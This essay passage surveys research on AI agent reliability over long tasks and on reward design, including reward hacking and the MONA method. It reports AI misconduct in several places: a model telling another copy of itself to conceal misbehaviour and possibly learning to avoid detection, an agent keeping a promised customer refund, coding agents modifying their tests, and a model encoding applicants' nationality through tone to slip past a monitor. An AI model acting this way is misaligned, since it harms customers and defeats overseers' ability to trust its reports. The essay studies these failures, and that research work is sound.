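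METR still concluded that the model was not far beyond the best existing systems. It based this on the long-term trend and on other test results supplied by OpenAI. OpenAI also had to approve the post before publication, though METR says the review didn't change its conclusions.

### A constant chance of failure

The philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple explanation for falling success rates in *Is there a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025). Suppose an agent has the same chance of making a fatal mistake in every minute of a task, measured in human time. Its chance of success then halves with each additional stretch of a fixed length, as a radioactive substance decays:

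P(success) = 2^(−t/h).

Under this model, any one horizon determines all the others. The 80% horizon is the t for which 2^(−t/h) = 0.8, or about 0.32h. The 99% horizon is about 0.014h.

METR's original figures for Claude Opus 4.5 can be used to test Ord's model. The 50% horizon was 289 minutes (4 hours 49 minutes), from which Ord's model predicts an 80% horizon of about 93 minutes. METR's estimate was 27 minutes. METR's curve is much flatter than Ord's, with more failures on short tasks and more successes on long ones. For a task four times as long as the 50% horizon, Ord's formula gives a 6 per cent chance of success, while a logistic curve through METR's two figures gives about 31 per cent.

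This doesn't prove that the chance of failure changes during a task, because tasks of the same length can differ in difficulty. METR found that, among tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Suppose an agent has a half-life of 1 hour on half of all tasks and 25 hours on the other half. Each task then fits Ord's model exactly. Over the whole collection, the 50% horizon is about 3 hours 27 minutes, from which the model would predict an 80% horizon of 67 minutes, but the actual 80% horizon is about 42 minutes. The difficult tasks cause most of the early failures, and the long tasks that the agent completes are mostly easier ones.

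Ord's model is still useful as a simple baseline, but a client shouldn't use it to decide how short a task must be for her to rely on the agent. For Opus 4.5, it puts the 99% horizon at about 4 minutes, while extending the logistic curve puts it at 7 seconds. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because it would need many more very short tasks to measure one, and a few broken tasks could spoil the result.

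### The horizon residual

Long tasks give an agent more chances to fail, so a low score on them doesn't by itself reveal a special weakness. Peng, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking the Residual*, propose a way to check for one. The tester divides a task into stages, each with its own test of success, and starts the agent at each stage with all the earlier stages correctly completed. If qᵢ is its chance of passing stage i from there, the prediction for a task with n stages is

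P_expected = q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ.

The tester then lets the agent do the whole task by itself, and records how often it succeeds, P_observed. The horizon residual is the natural logarithm of the ratio:

Γ = ln(P_expected/P_observed).

In Peng and colleagues' example, a programming agent has to make four repairs and succeeds on each one 80 per cent of the time when they are tested separately. The predicted chance of completing all four is 0.8⁴, or about 41 per cent. If the agent completes all four only 10 per cent of the time, the residual is ln(0.41/0.10), or about 1.41. The residual would be zero if the short tests predicted the result exactly, and negative if the agent did better than predicted, perhaps because it noticed and corrected its own mistakes.

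Peng and colleagues distinguish three causes of decline on longer tasks, each of which calls for a different check.

| Cause | In the four repairs | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Errors compound | Each repair is as easy as before, but all four must work | Multiply the success rates of the separate stages |
| The work is harder | The longer job contains a more obscure bug | Match the difficulty of the stages |
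| Earlier work gets in the way | The first repair leaves the code in a mess | Compare the agent's own history with a clean or shortened one |

The prediction of 41 per cent already allows for compounding, and for difficulty too if the stages are the same ones. The remaining shortfall may come from the third cause, which covers several different problems. A long record may distract the agent, the agent may have lost sight of the goal, or its earlier edits may have damaged the code. The shortfall may also come from the test itself. An agent that starts at the third repair has to be told what that repair is, and it may fail to work this out when it does the whole job. In that case the shortfall would be large even if nothing got harder as the agent went along.

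A tester can narrow the search by calculating the residual stage by stage. If rᵢ is the chance of passing stage i in a complete run that has gone well so far, then

Γ = ln(q₁/r₁) + ln(q₂/r₂) + … + ln(qₙ/rₙ).

Suppose the four terms are 0.2, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.1. The largest loss is at the third repair, where the success rate has dropped from 80 per cent to about 44 per cent. But the agent may have done the damage during the first repair, even if the effect didn't appear until the third. To find out, the tester has to change one thing at a time, for example by clearing the record between repairs while keeping the agent's changes to the code.

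The residual also requires a lot of runs. Peng and colleagues give an approximate formula for its variance,

Σ (1 − qᵢ)/(mᵢqᵢ) + (1 − P_observed)/(m₀P_observed),

where mᵢ is the number of tests of stage i and m₀ is the number of complete runs. With 50 of each in the example, the standard error is about 0.45, so a residual of 1.41 could plausibly be anywhere from 0.5 to 2.3. Nine tenths of the variance comes from the complete runs, only about five of which succeed. The formula assumes that all the tests are independent, and Peng and colleagues expect the true uncertainty to be larger when they share tasks.

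Multiplying the success rates of the stages doesn't suit every task. If the agent can retry a failed stage or reach the goal by several routes, the tester needs to simulate how one stage leads to another. If the predicted success rate is close to zero, as it would be for 50 stages at 80 per cent each, the tester learns almost nothing from another failure.

### Agents that inherit their own mistakes

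Three experiments that Peng and colleagues discuss come closer to isolating the effect of earlier work. In the first, Sinha and colleagues gave language models the simple task of updating a running record. They tested the models at the same turn, with histories in the same format, but varied how many of the earlier answers were wrong. The models were more accurate when fewer earlier answers were wrong. Since the histories were the same length, the errors themselves must have made the difference.

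Sinha and colleagues also show how much small improvements matter in a long sequence. If every step succeeds with probability p and one failure ruins the whole task, the success rate falls below one half after about ln(0.5)/ln(p) steps. That is 69 steps for an agent with 99 per cent accuracy per step and 693 for one with 99.9 per cent. A test of single steps could easily miss the difference between these two agents.

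ChainSWE is a benchmark, or standard set of test tasks, that measures how well agents build on their own code. It contains 304 bugs from 54 software projects, arranged in 100 chains. Agents fixed 58.9 per cent of the bugs on average when they started each one from a correct version of the code, but only 36.5 per cent when they had to continue from their own earlier changes. Compounding can't explain this drop, because the score is an average over single bugs and doesn't require an agent to fix the whole chain. In one standard setting, agents working through the chains failed 663 times on bugs after the first in a chain. In 318 of those cases, the same agent could fix the bug when it started from correct code.

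The gap is wider in SWE-Milestone, which has 98 stages of development from seven projects. Agents scored about 80 per cent or more when they attempted each stage separately, starting from a reference version. When they worked continuously on one body of code, the best score was 38.03 per cent. One agent's score on scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, fell from 93.2 per cent to 21.1 per cent. Peng and colleagues point out that these figures don't give a horizon residual, because nobody has combined the separate scores into a prediction for the continuous work. The figures do show that a high score on separate stages is poor evidence that an agent can be left alone with a project.

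Correcting the agent's work between stages should therefore help, and ChainSWE's results suggest by how much. But the comparison used perfectly correct code, which a client would have to pay someone to produce. The same problem arises when a manager's assistant that keeps the client's accounts enters a fee twice in January and carries the wrong balance through every later month.

### Succeeding every time

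A client who relies on an agent each month needs consistent results as well as a good average. *τ-bench* (Yao et al., 2024), a test of customer-service agents, introduced pass^k to measure the chance that an agent succeeds on a task in all k separate attempts. The better-known pass@k is the chance of at least one success in k attempts, which suits work where someone can pick out the best result. GPT-4o, then one of the strongest models, completed fewer than half of the tasks in a single attempt. On the shop tasks, its pass^8 was below 25 per cent.

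If an agent completes every task with the same probability p, pass^k is pᵏ. An agent that prepares a correct monthly statement 90 per cent of the time has a 28 per cent chance of getting through a year without an error. When the success rate varies between tasks, the average no longer determines pass^k. An agent that succeeds half the time on every two-hour task has a pass^6 of 1.6 per cent. If it instead resembles GPT-5 in METR's tests, and always succeeds on a third of the tasks, never on another third, and half the time on each of the rest, its average is still 50 per cent but its pass^6 is about 34 per cent.

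The second agent is far more useful, provided the client can find out which third of the tasks it completes reliably. She can do this only by repeating tasks, and METR's six runs are fairly few, since an agent with a 90 per cent chance of success on each attempt would succeed on all six more than half the time.

### Finding out why runs fail

Reading the records of failed runs is another way to look for causes. In *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) built a set of tests called HORIZON and collected more than 3,100 runs by versions of GPT-5 and Claude. The tasks involved websites, operating systems, databases and simulated robots. They define a task's length as the fewest actions needed to complete it, so that an agent's unnecessary actions don't make the task count as longer. Buying headphones for under $200, for example, has a length of eight actions, even if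 an agent takes fifty.

Wang and colleagues lengthened tasks in two ways. One adds necessary steps in the middle, such as another check of file permissions. The other joins several independent tasks into one. They then sorted the failures into seven categories:

- failing to notice that the surroundings have changed
- misunderstanding the instruction
- making a false assumption
- planning badly
- letting earlier mistakes build up
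- running out of memory
- forgetting a requirement that the agent had earlier taken into account

In one database task, an agent deleted the backup before it finished copying the data. In another, someone asked for a list of "churned" users without defining the word. The agent took this to mean anyone who had not logged in for 30 days, instead of finding out how the organisation used the word.

Because there were so many long records, Wang and colleagues used a language model to do most of the sorting. They checked it against human experts on 40 runs using kappa, a measure of agreement where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. Kappa was 0.84 between the model and the experts, and 0.61 among the experts themselves. That is good agreement for this kind of work, but 40 runs is a small sample for seven categories that can overlap.

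As tasks grew longer, planning and memory errors made up a larger share of failures, and Wang and colleagues conclude that larger models alone won't be enough. The failure labels don't fully support this conclusion, because they describe only how a failure looks in the record, and assigning a failure to a particular step is difficult for the reasons given in the earlier section on crediting single steps. Joining independent tasks also lowers the success rate through compounding. An agent that succeeds at each of three tasks 80 per cent of the time will complete all three only 51 per cent of the time, even if it plans and remembers as well as before. A comparison like Peng and colleagues' is therefore needed before blaming the agent's memory.

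### A year of running a vending machine

Most of these tasks end when the agent reaches a goal, but a simulated business keeps running, and its result depends on many small, individually easy decisions. In *Vending-Bench* (2025), Backlund and Petersson of Andon Labs gave language models $500 and a simulated vending machine. The agent had to order stock, set prices and pay a $2 daily fee. A run could use more than 20 million tokens, the fragments of words that these models process.

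Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best model at the time, finished with $2,218 on average over five runs, but its worst run ended with $476, less than it had at the start. Every model had runs that failed. An agent would misread a delivery date, try to sell goods that hadn't arrived and never recover. In one run, the agent decided to close the business, found that the daily fee was still leaving its account, and tried to report this to the FBI as a crime. The failures didn't clearly coincide with the model's context filling up, so a full context was probably not the main cause.

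Later models run the machine far more profitably than those older ones, but the problem of cheating has returned in a new form. In a later version of the test, the agent was instructed to do whatever it took to maximise its bank balance. Andon Labs reported in 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 made a record profit, and that it also promised a customer a refund and decided not to send it. Keeping that money raised the final balance, which was the measure of success. A client would want to know if her agent treated customers this way, and the balance alone would not show it.

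### From tests to real work

Companies have begun to publish how well their agents do on ordinary work. The November 2026 update of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* gives success rates for internal research tasks that agents attempted on their own.

| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

This is rapid progress, but it implies a 50% horizon of between two and three hours, whereas months earlier METR had put Claude Mythos Preview's at 16 hours or more. Success also depends heavily on the kind of work. Agents succeeded in 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a model's training and 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models for users.

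The figures also test Ord's model. If the chance of failure were constant, doubling the length of a task would square the success rate, so 46 per cent on tasks of about three hours would mean 21 per cent on tasks of about six. OpenAI found 35 per cent. For March, the model would have predicted 5 per cent, but the measured rate was 13 per cent. As with Claude Opus 4.5, success falls more slowly than the model predicts as tasks get longer, so tasks have to be much shorter for reliability to be high. A logistic curve through the two October figures reaches 80 per cent only when tasks are as short as 17 minutes.

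In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Naam reaches a similar figure for OpenAI, 16 minutes, after adjusting for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools. He gives nine minutes for Google. He finds that estimates of what METR's tests would show for current models are 33 times as long for OpenAI and 41 times as long for Google. He concludes that METR's chart badly misleads people about the real world.

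Part of that gap comes from how the times were measured. METR's times are for people new to a project, and Naam notes that an expert who knows the project might be up to ten times as fast, which would leave a factor of three or four. He also extrapolated his long estimates from a general index of capability, because METR's own measurements had stopped being reliable at 16 hours. METR's findings would lead us to expect the remaining gap. Its tasks are self-contained and a program can mark them, and METR has found that agents do worse on messier tasks and when people judge the whole result.

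Other tests of realistic work have produced similar results. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees, even though two of them led its capability index.

### Cost and the software around the model

An agent that succeeds may still cost too much. Tamindir's *En İyi Yapay Zeka Ajanı Yeni Testte Yüzde 12'yi Geçemedi*, an article on a Turkish technology site, describes GDPx, a test that the research firm SemiAnalysis announced in November 2026. The tasks cover 11 fields, including chip design, finance and law, and agents have up to eight hours for each one. The last column below shows the cost of an attempt divided by the success rate.

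| Model | Tasks completed | Cost per attempt | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 12% | $51.41 | $428 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 10.9% | $16.29 | $149 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 9.6% | $53.99 | $562 |

The most successful model costs nearly three times as much per success as the second. All these figures exclude the cost of finding the one good result among eight or ten, which could easily exceed the other costs for a legal or financial document. Every model scored zero in law, so the test produced no good results in that field. The ranking is also somewhat uncertain. SemiAnalysis says that safety filters blocked some of the work of Opus 5.5 and Astra, and that Astra comes first when the three affected fields are excluded.

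Costs on real work can be much higher, because people use agents all day. In October 2026, the median researcher at OpenAI used $2,400 worth a day at list prices, and one in ten used at least $23,000 worth. The researchers said they would give up a median of 30 per cent of their team's computing power to keep their best programming agents for three months. This suggests that they find the agents valuable despite the failures, though employees of the company that makes them are not typical customers.

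The GDPx scores reflect both the models and the software they ran in. Where possible, each model ran in its maker's own software, which gives it tools, stores its notes and controls what it sees next. To find out how much the software contributes, a tester has to try each model with each program. Suppose model A scores 40 per cent with one program and 55 with another, while model B scores 50 and 52. Switching to the second program adds 15 points to A's score but only two to B's, which moves A from ten points behind B to three ahead. The software's contribution therefore depends on which model is using it.

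The effect can also be small. When METR replaced its own simple software with Claude Code and Codex, Anthropic's and OpenAI's programming tools, it found no significant improvement in time horizons. The tasks were well defined, and good software may matter more when an agent has to keep track of a project for weeks. Either way, a client choosing an agent should test the combination of model and software she would use.

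### Behaviour that appears only in long use

Even careful tests may miss what an agent does over months. In July 2026, OpenAI reported that some unwanted behaviour in its agents had appeared only during long use. METR's June 2026 account of GPT-5.6 Sol mentions incidents that OpenAI found by monitoring its internal use of the model. In some of them, the model tried to instruct another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour.

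Tests miss some harmful behaviour because it is rare. If an agent does something harmful once in every 1,000 hours on average, there is an 82 per cent chance that it won't happen in 200 one-hour test runs, but it will happen about ten times in 10,000 hours of use. Testers can deal with rare behaviour by running more short tests, but this won't help if the behaviour depends on what has built up during a run, such as repeated failures to get past the same obstacle, or notes the agent left for itself days earlier. Testers then need runs as long as the real ones, and someone to read the records.

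METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had noticed and shared these incidents, since this suggests the company's monitoring would catch something worse. It also warned that fewer incidents in a later model would not necessarily be good news, because the model might have learned to avoid detection. METR says it can't settle this with the usual pre-release tests, because it would need deep access to the company's internal systems.

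## Choosing what the agent itself should optimise

A client may judge her manager by what her account is worth after ten years and still set him a different target, such as next year's return or her approval of each trade. The simplest choice is to give him the target she judges him by. If he can find the policy that scores highest on her measure, no other target can lead him to a higher score. This choice also means she has to write down only one aim, which he can apply in situations neither of them foresaw.

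This argument assumes that the agent can find the best policy, that a high score means a good result, and that the agent has no interests of its own. For most savings managers, human or software, at least one of these assumptions is false.

### The best program for a limited machine

A perfectly rational agent always takes the action with the highest expected utility, given what it knows. Finding that action takes time, so no real agent can be perfectly rational in a complicated setting. Russell and Subramanian's *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* gives the example of a chess program that would choose the right move but might take 10⁵⁰ times too long. A designer could make the program calculate before each move whether further thought is worth the time, but that calculation also takes time and is often harder than choosing the move.

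Russell and Subramanian therefore compare whole programs instead of single actions. A program is bounded-optimal if no other program that the same machine can run would do better in the same environment. In symbols, it is the program *l* that maximises

V(l, M, E), for all l that can run on M,

where M is the machine, E is the environment and V is the value of the history that results, including any losses caused by slow thinking.

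Suppose a manager can choose among 100 funds. Each would earn the client between $0 and $1,000, with every amount equally likely, and investigating a fund costs $5.

| Program | Average earnings | Cost of investigation | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investigate all 100 and buy the best | $990 | $500 | $490 |
| Investigate 13 and buy the best | $929 | $65 | $864 |
| Buy the first fund worth more than $900 | $950 | $50 | $900 |

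If the best fund so far is worth z dollars, investigating another improves on it by an average of (1,000 − z)²/2,000 dollars. This falls to $5 when z is $900, so the manager should stop once he finds a fund worth at least that much. The last program buys the best of the 100 funds only about one time in nine. A client who compared each purchase with the best fund available would think the program poor, although it earns her the most.

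The economist Herbert Simon used the term "satisficing" for deliberating until the agent finds an option that meets a preset level. Russell and Subramanian note that researchers studying satisficing could calculate the best level for certain problems, but they took the rest of the agent's design as fixed.

Limits can also change how agents should treat each other. Perfectly rational players defect from the first round of a repeated prisoner's dilemma if they know when it will end. Russell and Subramanian cite Abraham Neyman's theorem that a mostly cooperative equilibrium exists if each player is a simple machine whose number of internal states is less than exponential in the number of rounds. Such a machine may not have enough spare memory to count down to the last round.

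Bounded optimality defines the program a designer should look for, but not how to find it. Russell and Subramanian construct bounded-optimal programs for a simple class of machines and illustrate them with a mail-sorting facility. Nobody can search through all the programs that could manage a savings account, so a designer usually takes the program as given and changes what it optimises.

### Shorter horizons and designed rewards

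One adjustment is to give the agent a shorter planning horizon than the client's. In 2015 Nan Jiang and colleagues showed that this can improve results, as judged by the client's long-term measure, when the agent has to estimate how the world works from little data. A longer horizon increases the number of policies that could be best, which raises the risk that a bad policy looks best by chance.

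Suppose the client judges her manager by the total gain over two years, and he must pick one fund and hold it. Bonds pay $300 each year. Ten new funds each pay $200 in the first year and either $1,000 or nothing in the second. Nine have a one-in-five chance of paying the $1,000, so each pays $400 on average over the two years. The tenth has a one-in-two chance, so it pays $700 on average. The manager doesn't know these odds. He estimates them from each fund's past payments and chooses bonds unless a new fund looks better.

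| Records for each new fund | Average gain if he plans for two years | Average gain if he plans for one |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | $494 | $600 |
| 20 | $667 | $600 |
| Unlimited | $700 | $600 |

With two records for each fund, at least one of the ten almost always looks better than bonds, and 68 per cent of the time the manager buys one of the nine inferior funds. If he looks only at the first year, he compares $300 with $200 and buys bonds.

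The short horizon works here because the safe fund also pays more in the first year, but a short horizon is a crude substitute for handling uncertainty properly. If the manager knew that exactly one of the ten funds was good, he could use their records to calculate each fund's chance of being that one. Even the most favourable records, two payments from one fund and none from the rest, would give that fund only a 64 per cent chance. He would need more than 67 per cent to prefer it to bonds, so he would keep the bonds while still planning for both years.

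Another adjustment is to change the reward. Satinder Singh, Richard Lewis and Andrew Barto proposed in 2009 that a designer should treat the agent's reward as something to choose. If U(h) is the value that the designer puts on a history, the best reward is the R that maximises

E[U(h) | the agent pursues R].

The designer can choose U itself as R, so the best designed reward never does worse than U by the designer's own measure. It can do better if the agent is limited. For example, with two records for each fund, the client could tell the manager to subtract $600 from his estimate for any new fund. He would then always buy bonds and earn her $600 instead of $494, although she doesn't care in itself whether a fund is new.

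With 20 records for each fund, the same penalty would reduce her average gain from $667 to $600. The best reward therefore depends on what the agent knows and can do, and the client has to revise the reward as the agent improves. A client with one ten-year account can't try out many rewards, as software developers can in simulation.

### Why training can produce shortcuts

The opposite problem arises when an agent is good at raising a faulty score. Reward hacking means getting a high reward in a way the designer would not want if she understood it. Reinforcement learning makes the actions that led to a high reward more likely, whether they completed the task or exploited a flaw in the test. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026) summarises research in which coding agents exploited or modified the tests for their own programs when this earned reward. The cheating that METR found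 in GPT-5.6 Sol may have a similar cause.

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes single-step reward hacking from multi-step reward hacking, in which the high reward requires at least two steps and no single step is enough. Suppose a savings manager earns a bonus based on the account's value in December. In June he buys shares in an unlisted company, whose price he is allowed to estimate, and in December he gives a generous estimate. The purchase alone doesn't raise the account's value, and without it he would have no price to estimate. A client who reviewed each step separately might not object to either.

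People usually correct an agent's bad behaviour by changing its reward. This works only if they can recognise the behaviour as bad, which is harder when the agent uses a plan that no human understands.

### Training on forecasts instead of results

Farquhar and colleagues' method is called myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval (MONA). Ordinary reinforcement learning adjusts each action to increase the discounted total of all the rewards from that step onwards. MONA adjusts it to increase only

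r(sₜ, aₜ) + F(sₜ, aₜ),

where r is the immediate reward for taking action aₜ in state sₜ, and F is an overseer's forecast of how useful the action will be for the rest of the run. The agent can still learn long plans, but only by taking steps whose value the overseer can foresee. The June purchase earns whatever the overseer thinks of it in June, and the December bonus never counts towards it.

The forecast must not depend on what happens afterwards. Hindsight gave better ratings in the shopping experiment described earlier, but here, if the agent prepared a trick in June and it worked in December, hindsight would raise the score of the preparations.

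Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning on three tasks. In the first, a small Gemini model wrote ten tests for a programming problem, then wrote a program to pass them. Another model scored the tests on whether they were valid and correct, but not on whether they covered the whole problem. The program's score depended on how many of the tests it passed. The researchers used 649 problems for training and 500 for evaluation, and told the model to be a "bad programmer" to leave room for improvement during training.

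With ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests, then programs that passed them without solving the problem. It earned more reward than the model trained with MONA but did worse on separate, high-quality tests. Both methods used the same scores for each step. Ordinary training differed only by also counting the program's score towards the earlier step of writing the tests.

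In the second task, the model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it after seeing only the rewritten text. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The researchers built the data so that the applicant's cash flow predicted the right answer 70 per cent of the time and nationality always did. A right answer earned 1 and a wrong one −1, so an agent that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

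The ordinary agent scored above this limit, while its average penalty from the monitor stayed below 0.002 out of 1. It had learned to convey nationality through tone. In one pair of applications that differed only in nationality, it called the English applicant's finances worrying and described the Welsh applicant's more kindly. When the researchers swapped nationalities without changing the right answers, its score fell sharply. The MONA agent scored about 0.4 with or without the swap.

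The third task, Camera Dropbox, is a small grid where an agent should push one box into a hole. A camera ends the run when it sees a box go in. If the agent first blocks the camera with a box, it can push two boxes in and collect a reward of 1 for each. Farquhar and colleagues varied how many steps ahead the agent planned, known as its horizon. When the agent planned one step ahead and the overseer's forecasts were good, it did the task as intended. It was more likely to block the camera when it planned further ahead. When the researchers made the forecasts less accurate, the agent had to plan further ahead to do the task at all, but at some horizons it still did well without any hacking.

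### What MONA gives up

An agent trained this way will normally earn less of the measured reward, because it doesn't try to maximise the total. Farquhar and colleagues prove that the agent does at least as well as the overseer's own policy if the forecast is the value of continuing with that policy, although the agent may still miss good plans.

Suppose the overseer forecasts the chance of success for the client who wants $11,000 after three years by assuming that the manager will buy bonds in every later year. Under MONA, the manager learns to buy shares in the first year and switch to bonds if the market rises. This succeeds 60 per cent of the time, whereas the overseer's own policy of always buying bonds never succeeds. But after a first-year fall to $8,500, the overseer forecasts no chance of success with either fund, so the manager has no reason to buy shares again. The best plan buys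 shares again after that fall and succeeds 74.4 per cent of the time overall.

That plan is harmless, but MONA excludes good surprises as well as bad ones. Farquhar and colleagues mention AlphaGo, a program whose 37th move in one game of Go looked like a blunder to experts until AlphaGo won. An agent trained with MONA would be unlikely to learn such a move. They think this loss may be worth accepting for future systems whose plans people can't evaluate. For the systems of 2025, they recommended better monitoring instead.

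MONA also doesn't prevent reward hacking within a single step. In the programming task, a model could write a program that recognises each test and returns the expected answer. The designer has to choose steps small enough for someone to judge, and the agent still has a reason to make each step look better than it is. MONA doesn't rule out longer tricks either. The agent may happen to take the first step of one because that step looks useful for other reasons, or it may have picked up an aim from earlier training.

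The forecast also has to stay independent of outcomes. In a variation on the loan task, the researchers had a fixed copy of the model decide the loan from each rewritten application, then scored the application by rating that decision. The agent learned to influence the copy through tone, and nationality affected the decisions again. A prediction market could cause the same problem, because traders who spotted the hidden signal would forecast a high reward without mentioning how the agent would get it.

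Follow-up work suggests that good forecasts are hard to produce. The original Camera Dropbox experiments calculated them from a policy already known to be right. In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) instead trained simple models to supply the approval.

| | Ordinary training | MONA, exact forecasts | MONA, learned approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended behaviour | 7.7% | 99.9% | 11.9% |
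| Reward hacking | 91.5% | 0% | 0% |

The first two columns come from the original researchers' data. The last column shows Heath's best result, from a single run with 1,536 training steps, compared with roughly a million in the original work. The zero in that column is weak evidence of safety, because an agent that fails most of the time has little opportunity to cheat. Heath acknowledges that longer training might produce either competence or cheating.

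Scoring every step is not enough either. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) describes an experiment in which a judge model scored each of a chatbot's replies, and training increased the average score over whole conversations. Performance on a separate evaluation rose, then fell, while the judge's scores kept rising. The chatbot had learned habits such as asking several questions in one reply. The same habits appeared when training used single replies, so a shorter horizon would not have prevented them.

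### Effort that nobody measures

A human manager may also depart from the client's aims because he finds effort burdensome. The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed in 1991 that paying an agent for one task can draw his effort away from another. Radner's reviews, described earlier, work well when there is one kind of effort to encourage. But a savings manager has to choose investments, explain risks and plan for the client's tax bills. The investments produce a measurable return, but the quality of his explanations and tax planning may not show in any figure the client sees.

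Suppose the agent spends x hours a week on investments and y on advice, and this is worth 10√(xy) dollars to the client. For a fixed wage, he is willing to work 40 hours and divide them equally, which gives her 10 × √400 = $200. She then adds a bonus based on returns. He now works 50 hours, but spends 45 on investments and only 5 on advice, so she pays more for work worth only 10 × √225 = $150.

Holmström and Milgrom concluded that a fixed wage can be better than a bonus even when the client can measure some of the work accurately. A fixed wage works only if the agent will do a reasonable job without a bonus. Alternatively, the client can give the measurable work to one person on a bonus and the rest to another on a fixed wage.

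A software agent can neglect what nobody scores, even though it doesn't dislike work. In Farquhar and colleagues' programming task, the overseer checked whether tests were correct but not whether they covered the problem, and the agent given ordinary training sacrificed coverage.

### Paying for recent results or the whole record

The client also has to decide how much of the manager's record should affect his pay. Lagziel and Lehrer (2023), in *Performance Cycles*, study a manager whose fee depends on his results in the current and previous periods together. His gain in each period is

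R(qₜ₋₁ + qₜ) − eₜ,

where qₜ is his result, eₜ is the effort it cost him, and R is a fee that rises more and more slowly as the combined result grows. Getting better results also takes increasing amounts of effort.

After a good year, the manager already has half of a high two-year score, so further effort adds little to his fee and he slackens. After the poor year that follows, effort adds more to his fee, so he works harder again. For example, suppose he would pay 0.3q² to avoid the effort of producing a result of q, a two-year total of x brings a fee of 14x − x²/2, and his discount factor is 0.8. His best plan is to follow a result of q with one of 9 − q/2. After a year of 8, he produces 5, then 6.5, then 5.75, alternating below and above 6 and getting closer to it each year.

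Lagziel and Lehrer then let the fee depend on a running average of the whole record,

new average = (1 − λ) × old average + λ × latest result,

where λ is the weight on the latest result. The average now moves steadily towards one level instead of swinging around it. But putting more weight on the past lowers that level. An extra dollar of results raises the average by λ now, by λ(1 − λ) next year, and so on. With a discount factor of δ, the total is worth

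λ/(1 − δ(1 − λ))

to the manager. If δ is 0.8, this comes to 1 when only the latest year counts, 0.83 when λ is 0.5 and 0.56 when λ is 0.2. The loss of effort therefore comes from the manager's impatience, and a patient manager would slacken much less.

Lagziel and Lehrer cite two studies of investment firms in which top performers tended to become poor ones and vice versa. This fits their model but is weak evidence for it, because performance can also reverse when a firm's luck changes or when a successful fund attracts more money than it can invest well.

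In the model, the manager's incentive is strongest when only the latest year counts, but the client can learn very little about his skill from a single year. She could use the whole record to decide whether to keep him, but base any bonus mainly on recent work. She should also be careful about letting him choose the formula, because in the model a manager with a strong record gains from giving the past more weight, since he can rely on his reputation, while a manager with a poor record wants the client to forget it.

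### Comparing the options

| What the agent pursues | What the client must know | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Her own long-term measure | That the measure stays accurate when an agent tries to raise it | The agent exploits its faults or trusts poor estimates |
| The same measure over a shorter horizon | How far ahead the agent can predict reliably | It never makes slow but worthwhile investments |
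| A designed reward | How this particular agent will respond to it | The reward becomes unsuitable as the agent learns |
| Immediate reward plus forecasts (MONA) | Which steps are useful, before seeing the results | The agent learns little from poor forecasts, misses good plans or misleads the overseer in one step |
| A bonus on measured results | Which important tasks the measure leaves out | It neglects those tasks |
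| Her instructions, for a fixed wage | That it will work without a bonus | It slackens |
| A bonus on the last two periods | How much of the result is luck | Its effort rises and falls |
| A bonus on the whole record | How patient the agent is | It relies on past success |

She can combine several of these. With a human savings manager, she could pay a mostly fixed fee and approve large or irreversible moves before their results are known. This would avoid the worst incentives, provided she understands the moves well enough to judge them. With a software agent, she should keep at least one good measure out of its training. In the programming experiment, the reward used in training made the worse agent look better, and the researchers noticed only because they had kept separate tests.
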